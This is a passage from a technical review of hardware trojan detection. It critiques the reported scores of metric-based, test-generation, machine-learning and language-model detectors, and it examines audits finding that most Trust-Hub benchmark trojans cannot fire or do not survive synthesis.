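The standard controllability calculation gives each chip input a value of 1. The output of an AND gate is 1 only when all its inputs are 1, so the difficulty of setting it to 1, called CC1, is 1 plus the sum of the inputs' CC1 values. A single 0 makes the output 0, so the difficulty of setting it to 0, called CC0, is 1 plus the smallest of the inputs' CC0 values. A 16-input AND gate connected directly to chip inputs therefore has a CC1 of 17 and a CC0 of 2. If each of its inputs came from another such gate, its CC1 would be 16 × 17 + 1 = 273.

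COTD merges the two controllability values into one,

CC = √(CC0² + CC1²),

and plots each wire as a point, with CC on one axis and observability, CO, on the other. It then sorts the points into three clusters with an algorithm called k-means. The algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of three centers, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until the centers stay put. Ordinary wires should gather near the origin, while trojan wires should form clusters with a high CC or a high CO. COTD's output is one list of genuine signals and one of trojan signals.

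Salmani reports that the method missed no trojans and raised no false alarms on Trust-Hub's netlists, and that it took less than a minute to run. Every trojan signal lay more than 254 units from the origin, while the most distant ordinary signal lay between 12 and 101 units away, depending on the circuit. K-means makes three clusters even from a clean circuit, but the average distance between them was 18.45 in clean circuits, compared with 286.85 in circuits with trojans.

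One benchmark, s35932-T200, did not fit this pattern. The infected circuit's highest CC and CO were 17.02 and 20, against 8.48 and 12 in the clean host. Salmani counted 42 activations in 4,261 clock cycles and argues that ordinary testing would expose such a trojan. The host circuit has no rarely switching nets to build a trigger from. The claim of perfect detection therefore depends partly on ordinary testing to catch trojans that COTD's measures do not separate.

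The wide gap between trojan and ordinary signals may also be an artifact of the commercial program that supplied COTD's values, which, according to Gaikwad and colleagues, stops counting at 254. Every trojan signal lay just beyond that distance or farther, so all of them had probably reached the limit on at least one measure. Ordinary wires in a larger chip can reach it too and would then be hard to tell from trojan wires, so Gaikwad and colleagues expect false positives in practical designs. Cruz and colleagues traced the false alarms in their own test to a different cause, the payload.

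### MERO and tests for rare values

FANCI and COTD never run the circuit. MERO (2009) generates input patterns for a tester to apply to a chip, in the hope that one will trigger a trojan and produce a wrong output. There are too many possible trojans to target individually. Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues estimate in *MERO* that a small circuit of 451 gates allows about a billion triggers of up to four wires, and about 100 billion trojans. MERO therefore generates patterns that make each rare net take its rare value at least N times.

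The program starts with a golden netlist, a list of rare nets, a large set of random patterns and a value for N, usually 1,000.

1. Simulate each random pattern and count how many rare nets take their rare values.
2. Sort the patterns so that those with the highest counts come first.
3. Take the next pattern and flip its bits one at a time, keeping a flip only if it raises the count.
4. Add the modified pattern to the test set if it gives the rare value to at least one net that still needs it.
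5. Stop when every rare net has taken its rare value N times.

The reasoning behind N is statistical. Suppose that a trigger needs q independent nets to take rare values with probabilities p₁ to p_q. The first net takes its rare value N times in about N/p₁ random patterns. All q nets take theirs together in a fraction p₁ × p₂ × … × p_q of patterns. The expected number of activations is the product of the two:

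S = N × p₂ × p₃ × … × p_q

With N = 1,000 and probabilities of 0.1, a trigger of two nets would fire about 100 times and a trigger of four nets about once. EthernetMAC10GE-T710's trigger has 16 signals with probabilities of about 4% each, for which the formula gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ activations. The formula describes random patterns. MERO's bit flipping improves on them, but almost certainly not by the roughly eighteen orders of magnitude needed to expect one activation.

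MERO has no original Trust-Hub score because its paper predates the collection. Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on eight older academic circuits, two of which, s15850 and s35932, later became Trust-Hub hosts. They drew 100,000 random trojans per experiment and discarded those that no input could activate. Standard manufacturing tests activated 75% of the two-wire triggers on average, but only 20% of the four-wire triggers. MERO matched or exceeded the coverage of 100,000 random patterns with a test set about 85% shorter.

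These trojans were fairly easy to activate, since a value counted as rare if its probability was 0.2 or less, but activating a trojan often did not expose it. In the circuit c2670, random patterns set off 93% of the four-wire triggers but exposed only 30% of the trojans, because the payload's effect often did not reach an output. Papers could therefore report either 93% or 30% for the same test, depending on whether they measure trigger coverage or trojan coverage.

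If the defender has a golden model, such as the code that a company sent to an outside firm for synthesis, a mathematical proof can reveal a trojan without activating it. Farahmandi and colleagues turn gates into polynomials whose variables are 0 or 1. An AND gate becomes xy, and an XOR gate becomes x + y − 2xy. Suppose that the specification requires Z = AB, and that a trojan flips Z whenever a trigger signal T is 1. The delivered circuit then computes Z = AB + T − 2ABT. Subtracting the specification leaves T − 2ABT, so the gates behind Z do something extra. If the remainder is zero, that region of the circuit does exactly what the specification requires. On Trust-Hub circuits, Farahmandi and colleagues report gains of several orders of magnitude over earlier tools in locating trojans and in generating tests that activate them.

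### Learning from labeled netlists

In 2016 Hasegawa and colleagues had a program learn from labeled Trust-Hub netlists what trojan nets look like. They described each net by five numbers:

- the number of inputs to the logic gates two levels upstream;
- the number of logic levels back to the nearest flip-flop, a one-bit memory cell;
- the number of levels forward to the nearest flip-flop;
- the number of levels back to the nearest chip input;
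- the number of levels forward to the nearest chip output.

The first number tends to be high in a trigger, and the last tends to be low in a payload that leaks data through an output.

Hasegawa and colleagues used a support vector machine, which treats the five numbers as coordinates and looks for the boundary that best separates the trojan nets from the clean ones in the training circuits. They gave errors on trojan nets more weight because clean nets are much more common. The program classifies a new net by which side of the boundary it falls on.

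They reported a recall of 82.6%. In January 2026, *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* used their published counts to calculate a precision of 5.13%, which means about 95% of the flags were false. The classifier flagged about 50.5% of the clean nets on average, so an engineer who followed up every flag would have had to inspect about half of each circuit. Precision would be even lower in a collection with a smaller share of trojan nets. The 30 netlists used in the 2026 paper have 158 clean gates for each trojan gate, and at that ratio the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 1%.

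The 2026 paper describes Hasegawa and colleagues' data split as random in one place and leave-one-circuit-out in another. In leave-one-circuit-out testing, the classifier trains on every circuit but one and is tested on the one left out. Gaikwad and colleagues also describe the split as leave-one-out, and object that the training data still included the clean nets of the circuit under test, correctly labeled.

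*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* then ran the same five features through three classifiers: a support vector machine, a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, and XGBoost, which builds its trees one after another so that each corrects errors of the earlier ones. The paper trained the classifiers on a random 60% of the 56,959 gates in the 30 netlists, used another 20% to choose the threshold, and tested on the remaining 20%, which contained 72 trojan gates and 11,320 clean ones.

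| Classifier | Trojan gates found | Clean gates flagged | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 51 | 399 | 70.8% | 11.3% | 0.195 |
| Random forest | 38 | 27 | 52.8% | 58.5% | 0.555 |
| XGBoost | 50 | 54 | 69.4% | 48.1% | 0.568 |

The tree-based classifiers are clearly better than the support vector machine. XGBoost found nearly as many trojan gates with about one-seventh of the false alarms. The comparison between XGBoost and the random forest is much less certain because there are only 72 trojan gates. XGBoost's 95% confidence intervals are 38% to 58% for precision and 58.5% to 80% for recall. For all three classifiers, gates from the same circuit also appear in both the training and test data. XGBoost's F1 fell to 0.03 when whole host families were withheld from training.

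The support vector machine in the table flagged 3.5% of the clean gates, compared with the 50.5% implied by the original results. The two tests used the same features and type of classifier, but different circuits and thresholds.

Gaikwad and colleagues give an example of why results might not carry over from one host circuit to another. They planted the same eight-input trigger design in the RS232 serial port and in s38417. The difficulty of setting the trigger's final signal to 1 was 43 in RS232 and 271 in s38417. A classifier trained on one circuit to recognize unusually high values may apply the wrong standard to the other.

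Gaikwad and colleagues instead train the detector on the suspect design itself. A tool inserts many trojans into the design and labels their nets as trojan nets. It labels all the original nets as clean, although a few may belong to a real trojan. The researchers expect the inserted examples to outnumber these mislabeled nets by enough that the errors do little harm. After classification, a second program tries to assemble the flagged nets into complete trojans with a trigger and a payload. This step removed up to 92.85% of the false positives on Trust-Hub benchmarks.

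### Graphs and language models for RTL code

A buyer of RTL code can look for trojans before synthesis turns the code into gates. GNN4TJ, which Yasaei, Yu and Al Faruque published in 2021, converts the code into a data-flow graph. The nodes are signals and operations, and the connections show which values each node depends on. A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node and repeatedly updates it with information from neighboring nodes. It then combines these lists into one for the whole design, which a classifier uses to label the design as infected or clean. HW2VEC, an open-source toolkit from the same research group, lets others convert designs into graphs and train such networks on them.

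Faruque and colleagues quote published scores of 92% precision and 97% recall for GNN4TJ. The tool classifies each design as a whole, so a correct result does not tell an engineer which lines to remove.

Faruque and colleagues used general-purpose language models to detect trojans. In TrojanWhisper, a model first extracts general signs of a trojan, such as suspicious counters or unusual comparisons, from pairs of clean and infected Trust-Hub designs. A model then receives these signs with a new design, reports any trojans it finds, identifies the lines of the trigger and payload, and classifies the effect. The test set had 14 infected designs built on a 52-line memory controller, a 430-line serial port and a 768-line AES encryption unit. Faruque and colleagues used designs that went online after the models' training data ended, rather than Trust-Hub files, so that the models could not have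 memorized the test designs.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each found all 14 trojans without a false alarm. Llama 3.1 also found all 14, but reported four that did not exist. Faruque and colleagues then renamed variables, added redundant logic and rearranged the code without changing what it did. Gemini still found all 14, but GPT-4o and Llama each missed two, and Llama's false alarms rose to six.

The models were much worse at identifying the payload than the trigger. On the original code, 98% of the lines that GPT-4o named as part of a trigger were correct, but only 32% of those it named as part of a payload were. Gemini's figures were 82% and 46%. Faruque and colleagues call this measure "coverage", but their formula divides the number of correct lines by the number of lines the model named. It is therefore a form of precision and does not measure how many trojan lines the models missed.

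A perfect score on 14 designs is also weak evidence of perfect detection. A tool that finds only 81% of such trojans would still find all 14 about one time in twenty. The test included no clean designs, so its 100% precision does not indicate how often the models would report a trojan in a clean design.

*TrojanLoC*, from late 2025, uses language models in another way and tests them on far more designs. The researchers took about 4,000 clean Verilog designs and had GPT-4.1 make four infected versions of each, for a total of more than 17,000. Each version contained one trojan with a different kind of effect. The researchers removed comments that mentioned trojans and replaced telltale variable names, then used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing.

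The detector uses a language model further trained on RTL code to convert each piece of the code into a list of numbers. It averages these lists over the whole design to represent the module, and over each line to represent that line. A second network compresses each average to 128 numbers, which XGBoost-type tree classifiers use to classify the module or line. The line classifier also uses the surrounding lines. Including one neighbor on each side raised its F1 for trojan lines from 0.81 to 0.88, presumably because a trigger condition and its payload are often next to each other.

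The best versions reached an F1 of 0.99 for whole modules. The best F1 was 0.89 for trojan lines and 0.96 for clean lines, an average of 0.93.

*TrojanLoC* also compares its detector with earlier ones on the new designs. TrojanSAINT, a graph network that works on netlists, was among them.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN4TJ | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
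| TrojanSAINT | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| TrojanLoC, CL-Verilog with XGBoost | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

About 80% of the designs contain a trojan, so a program that called every design infected would have an accuracy of 0.80, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. TrojanSAINT did no better than that on accuracy or F1. GNN4TJ's precision of 0.66 is below the 0.80 that random flagging would give, and its recall of 0.20 is far below the published 0.97. GNN4TJ could not process 14% of the designs, and 21% failed to synthesize for TrojanSAINT, so each tool's scores cover only the remaining designs.

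GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 0.94 without training on these trojans, so many of them may be conspicuous. The instructions to GPT-4.1 were meant to produce "clear semantic and structural malicious patterns". Given its scores and the 80% share of infected designs, GPT-4o must have wrongly flagged roughly 4% of the clean designs. This partly fills the gap left by Faruque and colleagues' test on 14 infected designs.

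### The best results of 2025 and 2026

*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* reports two other high scores from 2025 in its literature review. Rathor and Rastogi's HT-Pred uses a deep neural network to decide from 605 features whether a circuit contains a trojan, and it was 98.95% accurate on 479 Trust-Hub circuits. SALTY, by Mahfuz and colleagues, classifies single gates with a graph network, using 125 features of each gate's surroundings. It found 98.47% of the trojan gates and correctly passed 98.14% of the clean ones. Each test of SALTY used a host family that was absent from the training data, so its result is probably the strongest recent one for Trust-Hub netlists.

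Rules written by hand can still compete with learned detectors. In 2025 the chip design software company Cadence ran a contest in which trojans were planted in RTL code and teams had to find them after synthesis had turned the code into gates. There were ten known trojan types, and the organizers supplied labeled netlists for practice. Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026) studied these netlists in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* and wrote rules for each type in a tool called LoRD. For a trojan that leaks a key, for example, the rule looks for a long chain of flip-flops that feed one another, together with XOR gates that mix their values with other signals. If several rules find a match, LoRD uses the one that marks the most gates.

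LoRD averaged 2.957 out of 3 contest points on the infected designs and processed all 60 hidden test netlists in under a minute. Nader Tehrani and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model, on the labeled netlists, but it located the trojans only moderately well. They conclude that synthesis leaves recognizable structures, and that a general learning method gains little when the trojan types are known. However, an eleventh type would need a new rule, the same objection Farahmandi and colleagues had raised to an earlier detector that found Trust-Hub trojans with hand-made templates.

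| Work | Circuits | Unit classified | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HT-Pred | 479 Trust-Hub circuits | Whole circuit | Infected and clean about 1 to 1 | Accuracy 98.95% |
| SALTY | Trust-Hub netlists | Gate | Each host family held out in turn | Recall 98.47%, false positive rate 1.86% |
| *TrojanLoC* | Over 17,000 designs with trojans by GPT-4.1, plus clean versions | Module | 80% training, 20% test | F1 0.99 |
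| *TrojanLoC* | The same designs | Line | 80% training, 20% test | Average F1 up to 0.93 |
| *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* | 30 Trust-Hub netlists | Gate | Random 60/20/20 split | F1 0.57 |
| Nader Tehrani and colleagues | Contest netlists with ten known trojan types | Whole design, then its gates | Rules set on public netlists, test on 60 hidden ones | 2.957 of 3 points |

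The scores in the last column can't be used to rank the detectors. HT-Pred's 98.95% can't be compared directly with an F1 of 0.57, because a detector that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of about 50% on HT-Pred's balanced circuits and 99.4% on the gates of the 30 netlists. The engineer must also still find the trojan inside a circuit that HT-Pred flags.

The same detector can have very different precision depending on the share of trojans in the test set. If SALTY's recall of 98.47% and false positive rate of 1.86% held everywhere, its precision would be 99.5% in a set with four infected items for every clean one, like the designs of *TrojanLoC*, and 98.1% in a balanced set like HT-Pred's. In the 30 netlists, where clean gates outnumber trojan gates 158 to 1, its precision would be 25%, or three false alarms for each trojan gate found.

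Authors also choose how their detector trades missed trojans against false alarms. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* trained 31 small classifiers and had them vote on each gate. With one way of weighting the votes and a standard threshold, the group had a recall of 88.9% and a precision of 1.7%. With different weights and a different threshold, the same classifiers had a recall of 34.7% and a precision of 78.1%. The version that looks better depends on whether a paper reports only recall or only precision.

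Faruque and colleagues nevertheless compare their 100% precision and recall with the scores of eleven earlier methods and call their own performance superior. Four of the eleven also have 100% recall, but no stated precision. GNN4TJ is listed with 92% precision and 97% recall, but these scores are a poor guide to how it would do on other circuits, since its recall on the designs of *TrojanLoC* was 20%.

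Comparisons are more reliable when one team runs several detectors on the same circuits. In such comparisons, XGBoost beats a support vector machine with Hasegawa's five features, and a classifier trained on trojans written by GPT-4.1 recognizes more of them than GPT-4o does without such training. But the team usually knows its own detector best and has more reason to tune it than the others.

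## Whether the benchmark circuits contain working trojans

The scores in the previous section are based on the assumption that each planted trojan would do what its documentation describes. Krieg tested that assumption in 2023 and reported that it held for only three of 83 benchmarks: BasicRSA-T100, memctrl-T100 and wb_conmax-T300. The other 80 had undocumented faults. Some trojans could never activate, and some disappeared when synthesis turned the code into gates.

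The audit left out the eight layouts and the two TRIT entries. It also skipped the netlists built on b15, b19, s15850 and the Ethernet controller, because other netlists contain similar trojans. That leaves 82 of the 106 catalog entries, which matches the 82 rows in the published table of results, so the stated total of 83 seems to be off by one. The counts below use those 82 rows.

### Four properties, all required

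Krieg assumes a skilled attacker who supplies a compromised circuit block. The block has to work as a drop-in replacement for the clean one. A buyer will connect it according to the vendor's documentation and may notice anything that deviates from it. From this he derives four properties that a trojan benchmark needs:

- Correctness: the host circuit and the trojan both behave as specified, and the code follows good design practice, so that ordinary design tools raise no warnings.
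- Maliciousness: the trojan harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its data, and the attacker can set it off deliberately.
- Stealthiness: the trojan stays hidden during design and testing. It almost never activates by accident, and it adds no visible files, modules or ports. Even its indentation matches the surrounding code.
- Persistence: synthesis can turn the trojan into gates, and routine optimization does not remove it.

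Each property is either true or false, and a benchmark is effective (E) only if all four are true:

E = C ∧ M ∧ S ∧ P

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a trojan with one fault gets the same verdict as a trojan with four. Krieg reached each verdict by comparing the files and top-level structure of the clean and infected designs, simulating the infected design before and after synthesis, and reading the code.

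### AES-T800, step by step

Krieg's worked example is AES-T800, an encryption unit whose trojan is supposed to leak the secret key through a covert channel after four particular 128-bit plaintexts arrive in order.

The clean design has six files. The infected one has ten, because it lacks one of the original files and adds five new ones, including one named Trojan_Trigger.v. It also has a new top module, the outermost part of the block, to which the buyer connects the rest of the chip. This module contains the original encryption unit and two modules labeled Trigger and Trojan, and it has an input and an output that the original specification does not mention. For the attack to work, a buyer would have to use the new top module by mistake and connect both extra ports.

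Krieg then simulated the RTL code with the test bench from the package. The trigger signal stayed at 0 until the four plaintexts had arrived and then changed to 1, as documented. When he synthesized the design and repeated the test, the signal changed to 1 as soon as the reset ended, before the plaintexts had arrived.

The cause seems to be the way the code stores its progress through the sequence. The trigger needs four bits of memory, one for each plaintext. Designers normally keep such bits in flip-flops, which change only at a tick of the clock. The trigger code does not refer to the clock and does not specify a new value for the four bits when the input matches none of the plaintexts. For such code, the Verilog synthesis standard requires a latch, a memory cell that can change at any time while its control signal is on and is therefore sensitive to small differences in when signals arrive.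 Krieg's synthesis tool inserted four latches. Verification engineers routinely search for unintended latches because they often point to a bug, so these would also draw attention to the trojan. Schematics that Slayback published in 2015 also show latches in the triggers of AES-T500 and AES-T700.

The payload combines the lowest byte of the key with a pseudo-random sequence and sends the result to the extra output. After synthesis it produces the same sequence earlier, because the trigger is already on. If the buyer leaves the extra output unconnected, the trojan has no effect, and synthesis may remove all of it. Krieg thought a buyer was so unlikely to connect the output that he did not try to recover the leaked key bits from a physical measurement.

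AES-T800 has only one of the four properties, maliciousness. It tests a detector differently depending on whether the detector reads the RTL code, which contains a rare trigger, or the synthesized netlist, which contains either a trojan that is always on or no trojan at all.

### Results by host circuit

Grouping the published verdicts by host circuit shows where the benchmarks fail.

| Host circuit | Benchmarks | Correct | Malicious | Stealthy | Persistent | All four |
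|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 28 | 3 | 22 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| RS232, RTL | 14 | 0 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| RS232, netlist | 11 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| s35932, s38417, s38584 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| MC8051 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| PIC16F84 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BasicRSA | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| wb_conmax | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| vga_lcd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| memctrl | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
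| Total | 82 | 8 | 75 | 34 | 46 | 3 |

Correctness is by far the rarest property. Only three benchmarks pass, all of them RTL designs, and none of the 23 netlists passes. BasicRSA-T100 is a simple example of a working trojan. As Slayback describes it, a comparator checks the input against one fixed 32-bit value, and on a match the circuit outputs its private key exponent instead of the encrypted message. Krieg especially recommends memctrl-T100 as a model for future benchmarks because it combines hardware with software that exploits it.

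His overview of earlier studies also lists the host circuits on which several detectors were tested. FANCI, VeriTrust and VIPR (by Gaikwad and colleagues) were all tested on hosts for which none of the audited trojans passed.

### Triggers that cannot fire

For many of the netlists, Krieg could not activate the trojan. He used a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to look for inputs to the trigger that would turn on the trigger's output. In almost all cases, including wb_conmax-T100, the solver found none. He does not say how many triggers he tried.

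Slayback had reached a similar result by hand for the eleven RS232 netlists, T1000 to T2000. He started at the trigger's output and worked backward through the gates, noting the value each wire must have for the trojan to fire. In RS232-T1000, one branch of the trigger requires a certain wire to be 1. The same wire feeds an XOR gate in another branch. That gate must output 1, so its two inputs must differ. Other requirements force the gate's other input to be 1, so the shared wire would have to be 0, and no input to the chip can satisfy both branches.

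He found contradictions in T1100, T1400 and T1500 too. Six other triggers have no such contradiction, but all require the counter for transmitted bits to be at 13 or 14. The circuit sends eight bits at a time, so the counter may never get that high. The eleventh, T1800, switches on through an extra input, but its output is not connected to anything.

None of the eleven trojans activated in Slayback's simulations, but this is weaker evidence than the traces because the simulations relied on gate libraries he wrote himself. The library for the 90-nanometer files contains at least one gate with a misplaced inversion. The contradiction in T1000 follows from how ordinary gates are connected and does not depend on that library.

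These findings are hard to reconcile with what Shakya and colleagues wrote in 2017. Their procedure uses a test generator to check that each trigger can fire, "because an adversary will never insert a functional Trojan that will never get triggered." They also write that the netlist benchmarks come with the exact patterns that trigger the trojans. But Slayback found no test bench in any RS232 package, and no triggering values in the documentation of the RS232 netlists.

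The check may not have covered every benchmark. Shakya and colleagues call it a separate procedure and do not list the circuits that went through it. The test generator may also have used the scan chain, which lets factory testers load values directly into flip-flops. A tester could set the bit counter to 13 this way even if the counter never reaches 13 in normal use. Neither explanation would make T1000 a working trojan.

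The published activation probabilities do not show that a trigger can fire either. RS232-T1200, one of the six that need a count of 13 or 14, has a stated probability of 8.47 × 10⁻¹¹. Shakya and colleagues may have calculated this as they do for rare nets, by assuming that each memory cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If so, the calculation would give a four-bit counter a one-in-eight chance of being at 13 or 14, whether or not it can reach those values.

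Krieg blames the dead triggers on the choice of wires, since the suite's method favors wires that factory tests cannot check. This probably does not explain the nine netlists on s35932, s38417 and s38584, because Shakya and colleagues found no untestable faults in those hosts. A more likely cause is that the rare values cannot occur together. Many of the netlists also have a wiring mistake in the trigger. Both inputs of one AND gate come from the same signal, and a signal that should probably feed the gate is left unconnected. The trigger then depends on fewer signals than its designers intended.

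### Logic that disappears and hosts that do not work

Thirty-six of the 82 benchmarks fail on persistence. In the four PIC16F84 designs, the trigger is a counter that relies on latches and misbehaves after synthesis. Krieg checked these with a second set of design tools to rule out a fault in the first. Many AES trojans disappear because they connect only to outputs that a buyer would leave unused. Slayback had the same problem with AES-T500, whose payload only uses power. His design software did not display the payload's inner logic until he added an output to it.

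The RS232 RTL files have a different problem, which is that the host circuit, according to Krieg, cannot send data even without a trojan. In ten of the fourteen files, T100 to T901, he found that the trojan works as intended, remains hidden and survives synthesis, but all ten fail on correctness. Slayback's notes, however, describe a clean version that sends data properly. That version may differ from the files Krieg tested, since Slayback put it together himself, or the fault may appear only after synthesis.

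Other trojans work, but not as documented. RS232-T2100 to T2400 should only clear the signal that indicates a received byte, but they also erase the byte. In AES-T2300 to T2800, most of the triggers depend on internal signals that are supposed to change rarely but change several times even in a short test. Some triggers are four-bit counters, which run through all their values in 16 steps and could easily fire during routine testing.

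Krieg's rating of AES-T2300 to T2800 as not malicious is debatable. His reason is that they only flip the last bit of the encrypted output, and he cannot see what an attacker would gain. But changing one bit of an AES ciphertext makes the whole 16-byte block decrypt to nonsense, which harms the integrity of the data and so meets his definition of malicious. Even if they counted as malicious, these six circuits would still fail on stealthiness.

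Elsewhere Krieg may be too lenient. He rates RS232-T200 and T1800 as persistent, but Haider, Jin and van Dijk (2016) note in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* that T200 has no payload and that synthesis would remove the harmless payload of T1800. Slayback had to add an output to T200 to stop his software from deleting the trojan. Krieg also counts a trojan as persistent once it survives the first stage of synthesis, before a tool maps the design to the gates of a particular manufacturing process. The true number of persistent trojans may therefore be below 46.

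### Mostly simple triggers

Haider and colleagues classified the suite's trojans by how they are built. About 40 of the benchmarks in their table have predictable host circuits and deliver their payload through ordinary inputs and outputs. In all of them, the trigger activates the payload through a single wire. The trigger may still depend on many signals, as the 16-input comparator in EthernetMAC10GE-T710 does, but its result travels along one wire. A wire that stays at 0 through all ordinary testing is easy for a detector to find, and an attacker could use a less obvious arrangement.

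They also estimated how often an activated trojan would leave the output looking normal. Their upper estimate is 50% for several of the netlists and 99% for s38417-T200, so a tester who triggered that trojan would probably not notice. They based the estimates on the gates between the trigger and the output and did not test whether the trigger could fire. The table therefore lists RS232-T1000 and T1100 without distinction from the other trojans, although Slayback had shown a year earlier that their trigger conditions are contradictory.

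### Whether the rule is too strict

Much of the result depends on the correctness requirement. Without it, 33 of the 82 benchmarks would pass instead of three. Dropping the stealthiness requirement instead would let five pass, and dropping maliciousness or persistence would leave the number at three.

The 33 that failed include 20 netlists whose triggers may never fire, and failing these seems fair. They also include nine of the RS232 RTL files, whose trojans work inside a faulty host. These nine are still usable for many experiments. For example, a program that searches the code for suspicious conditions can be tested on them even if the serial port cannot send data. Counting them as working would raise the total from three to twelve.

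The stealthiness property combines faults that matter for different tools. Extra files and inconsistent indentation don't affect a detector that reads a netlist, because synthesis discards both, but a language model that reads the source code could find the trojan in AES-T800 from the file name alone. The AES benchmarks lack stealthiness because they use separate modules, but Slayback considered them the best in the suite for newcomers, partly because the trigger and payload are in separate files. He recommended that future benchmarks keep the trigger and payload in separate modules.

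Judging each benchmark for a particular use would therefore be more informative than giving it a single verdict. A tool that reads RTL needs code that resembles what an attacker would write, even if the code would fail in hardware. A tool that reads netlists needs trojan gates that survive synthesis. Tests that try to activate the trojan need a trigger that can fire, a payload with a visible effect and a host that works. Power measurements need a finished circuit in which the trojan stays as inactive as its designer intended, and the synthesized AES-T800 does not meet that condition. Researchers can select benchmarks in this way from Krieg's published table, which gives the four verdicts separately.

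He asked for either a thorough review of the suite or clear documentation of its limits, and suggested that some researchers may have to repeat their experiments on improved circuits. His guidelines for new benchmarks include short trojan code, a test bench that demonstrates the attack, and some benchmarks whose contents are unknown to those testing detectors on them. No repaired version of the suite seems to have followed, and researchers were still publishing results on the original netlists in 2026.

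### What it means to detect a trojan that does not work

A detector that flags the trigger of RS232-T1000 has found a group of gates that combines many signals into one and leads to an important output. A working trojan could look the same, so the result is some evidence that the detector recognizes the structure of a trigger. It is weaker evidence that the detector would find a real attack, because an attacker has to choose signals that he can influence and that can all take the required values at once. The resulting triggers may look different from those in the suite.

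Trojans that can never be triggered lower the scores of detectors that look for wrong behavior, while detectors that look for suspicious structures can still score well. A circuit with such a trojan gives the same outputs as the clean circuit for every possible input. A proof tool that compares the two and reports no difference is correct, but it is scored as having missed a trojan. Test patterns designed to activate trojans cannot activate these either.

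This affects much of the published evidence. Of the 30 netlists in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, 22 come from the RS232 packages whose trojans Slayback could not activate. The recall of its XGBoost classifier therefore mostly measures how well it recognizes gates labeled as trojans, whether or not they could do any harm. The false positive rate is less affected, because the clean gates come from ordinary circuits.

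Researchers could avoid the problem by confirming that each trojan fires after synthesis and reporting the results for working trojans separately. But the suite has few working trojans. Three benchmarks passed the audit, and a detector that finds only 37% of such trojans would still find all three about one time in twenty. With the nine usable RS232 files added, a detector would have to find 78% of such trojans to have the same chance of finding all twelve. That calculation assumes the twelve trojans are independent tests, but nine of them share the same host circuit.

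## How shared circuits and rare trojans change a detector's score

Shared host circuits also make it easy to overrate a detector that learns from labeled examples. If researchers train it on RS232-T1000 and test it on RS232-T1100, most of the test circuit was already in the training data. In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues published an experiment that measures how much this overlap raises the score. Separately, trojans make up a larger share of the benchmark than they would of a real design, which makes precision look better than it would be in use.

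### Three ways to divide the same gates

The experiment uses 16 Trust-Hub netlists from five host families, where a family is all the files that share one host circuit.

| Host family | Trojan gates | Clean gates | Clean gates per trojan gate | Netlists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS232 | 89 | 1,416 | 16 | 7 |
| s15850 | 26 | 2,156 | 83 | 1 |
| s35932 | 62 | 16,279 | 263 | 3 |
| s38417 | 71 | 15,987 | 225 | 3 |
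| s38584 | 92 | 12,946 | 141 | 2 |
| All five | 340 | 48,784 | 143 | 16 |

Xiao and colleagues describe each gate by 36 features. Thirteen concern structure, such as the number of inputs and the distance to the nearest flip-flop, 16 give the type of gate, and seven estimate how often the surrounding signals change. They then train a random forest, XGBoost and logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features. Each model goes through three tests, which differ in how they separate the training data from the test data:

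- Pooled split: all 49,124 gates go into one pool, which the researchers divide at random into ten parts. The model trains on nine parts and classifies the tenth, until every part has had its turn. Gates from the same circuit, and even from the same trojan, end up on both sides.
- Circuit holdout: the model trains on 15 netlists and classifies the gates of the remaining one. When that one is RS232-T1000, the training data still include six other RS232 netlists.
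- Family holdout: the model trains on four families and classifies the fifth, so it has never seen the host circuit.

The features, model settings, rule for weighting the rare trojan gates and threshold of 0.5 stay the same throughout. Xiao and colleagues compute each score within a family and then average the scores across the five families, so the small RS232 family counts as much as s35932.

A model trains on about 306 trojan gates in the pooled split and on 248 to 314 in the family holdout, depending on the family. Training on at most a fifth fewer trojan gates might explain some of the drop in scores, but probably not most of it.

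| Model | Test | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Pooled | 0.854 | 0.06% | 0.914 | 0.978 |
| Random forest | Circuit holdout | 0.574 | 0.11% | 0.636 | 0.851 |
| Random forest | Family holdout | 0.391 | 0.31% | 0.460 | 0.577 |
| XGBoost | Pooled | 0.937 | 0.11% | 0.946 | 0.976 |
| XGBoost | Circuit holdout | 0.728 | 0.24% | 0.732 | 0.817 |
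| XGBoost | Family holdout | 0.549 | 0.74% | 0.464 | 0.544 |
| Logistic regression | Pooled | 0.943 | 8.74% | 0.286 | 0.778 |
| Logistic regression | Circuit holdout | 0.791 | 9.77% | 0.227 | 0.663 |
| Logistic regression | Family holdout | 0.692 | 6.13% | 0.246 | 0.609 |

Both tree-based models' F1 scores are about half as high on the family holdout as on the pooled split. On any one split, the two models' scores differ by less than 0.1. If one paper tested a random forest with a family holdout and another tested the same random forest on pooled gates, they would therefore seem to describe two very different detectors.

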